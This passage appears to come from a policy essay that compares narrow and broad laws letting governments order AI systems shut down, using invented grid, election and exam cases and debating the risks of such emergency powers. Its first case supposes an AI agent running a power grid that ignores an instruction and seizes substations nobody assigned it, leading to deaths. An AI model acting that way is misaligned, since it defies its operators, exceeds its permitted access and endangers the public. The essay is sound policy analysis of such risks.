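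In the first case, an AI agent helps to run a power grid. At noon it ignores an instruction and starts taking control of substations that nobody assigned to it. At 3 p.m. two million people lose power, and 12 die by evening. The first country's minister can act at noon, but the second country's minister must wait until 3 p.m.

People could die in those three hours, though the gap matters less often than it seems. A grid operator that sees the problem and can turn the agent off will probably do so without an order, and if it can't, an order won't help under either law. The narrow law fails when a company could stop its system but refuses, perhaps because it disagrees about the danger. David Sacks said Anthropic had done roughly that in June.

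In the second case, posts written with chatbots spread two days before an election, falsely claiming that one party has poisoned the water supply, and a crowd burns down a polling station. Nobody knows which chatbot produced the posts, so the minister wants the three most popular chatbots to stop answering political questions until the polls close.

A "public safety" law easily allows this, since there has been real violence. The narrow law wouldn't allow it even if the crowd had killed 12 people, because the chatbots did what their users asked. The country would have to rely on the police, public corrections and the removal of particular posts. An order would probably have prevented little anyway, as the rumour was already circulating and people can write new ones themselves. It would also have taken a useful tool from every party's volunteers just before the vote.

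In the third case, the education ministry wants chatbots to stop answering photographed questions on eight mornings of school exams. Cheating doesn't threaten public safety, but Indian states cut the internet for exams under a similar legal standard, so the minister would probably sign the order. The narrow law forbids it, so schools would have to keep phones out of the exam hall.

| Invented case | "Public safety" law | Narrow law | What the narrow law misses |
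| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid agent | Allows an order at noon | Allows an order from 3 p.m. | Three hours in which a company might refuse to act |
| Election rumours | Allows it | Forbids it | Any violence that a pause would have prevented |
| School exam | Allows it in practice | Forbids it | Some cheating with phones |

Neither law stops the education ministry from asking the companies for a favour. Publishing such requests would at least let the public see them.

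### Whether to create the power at all

Some opponents want no AI shutdown power at all. Charles (2026) warns in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the American bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The Washington Examiner opinion piece also rejects a kill switch, but mainly on the grounds that it would create dangers of its own. A fuller argument would be that any such power will widen. IEEPA supports this well, because Congress wrote it to restrain presidents and its use still became routine.

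Not every emergency power has widened. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds surprisingly little abuse of US national emergency powers before 2019, apart from those under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Presidents made the few other declarations in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. This is only partly reassuring, because Goitein credits presidents' self-restraint, which ended when Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. The drafter of an AI shutdown law can't count on such restraint if it depends on who is president.

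Having no shutdown power at all may not be politically realistic either. Frazier cites a poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused. A serious incident could push even a reluctant legislature into passing a careless law.

A second group argues that without a proper statute, officials will stretch other laws. Rozenshtein holds this view and wants Congress to set standards and a process. He also quotes an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published just before the June order. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Ted Lieu similarly wants the government to have "clear authority and process", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

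The June order and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic are both good evidence for this position. The Pentagon used a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

But even when a proper statute exists, officials can stretch another one. Congress had already passed several detailed tariff laws when Trump turned to IEEPA, which he read as giving him more freedom. Hours after the Supreme Court ruled against him, he announced a temporary 10 per cent import surcharge under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. No president had used that section before, according to *Section 122 Tariffs* (2026).

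The stricter the conditions in a narrow AI law, the more attractive the export rules become to an official who can't meet them. The law would therefore need an exclusivity clause barring the government from using any other power to make a company withdraw an AI system from the public. The American bill has no such clause. Courts would still have to enforce an exclusivity clause, and export officials would reasonably want an exception that lets them stop a company from handing model weights to a foreign army.

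The third position is that some widening is acceptable if it leaves governments ready for a danger that nobody foresaw. ControlAI comes closest to this position, since it wants governments to be able to act on evidence of an emergency that hasn't happened yet. The Brennan Center wants strict limits, but its brief gives the general reason for allowing some flexibility, which is that emergencies are sudden and unexpected, so Congress may be unable to write suitable powers in advance. For example, a list of AI incidents written in 2026 could easily leave out the kind of disaster that happens in 2029.

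The grid case shows that this is a strong objection to the narrow law. The best reply is to keep that law and add a broad power that is hard to use often. The added power could let a minister shut down each system for 24 hours once a year, on specific evidence of an imminent danger to many lives. After that, the minister would have to meet the narrow law's test or ask the legislature for a new law.

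Such a power would cover the grid agent at noon. One weakness is that a dishonest minister could also use it against the election chatbots for a day, so the rule requiring a judge's prior approval before elections should apply here too. A minister who used the year's only order on the first morning of the exam would have none left for the other seven.
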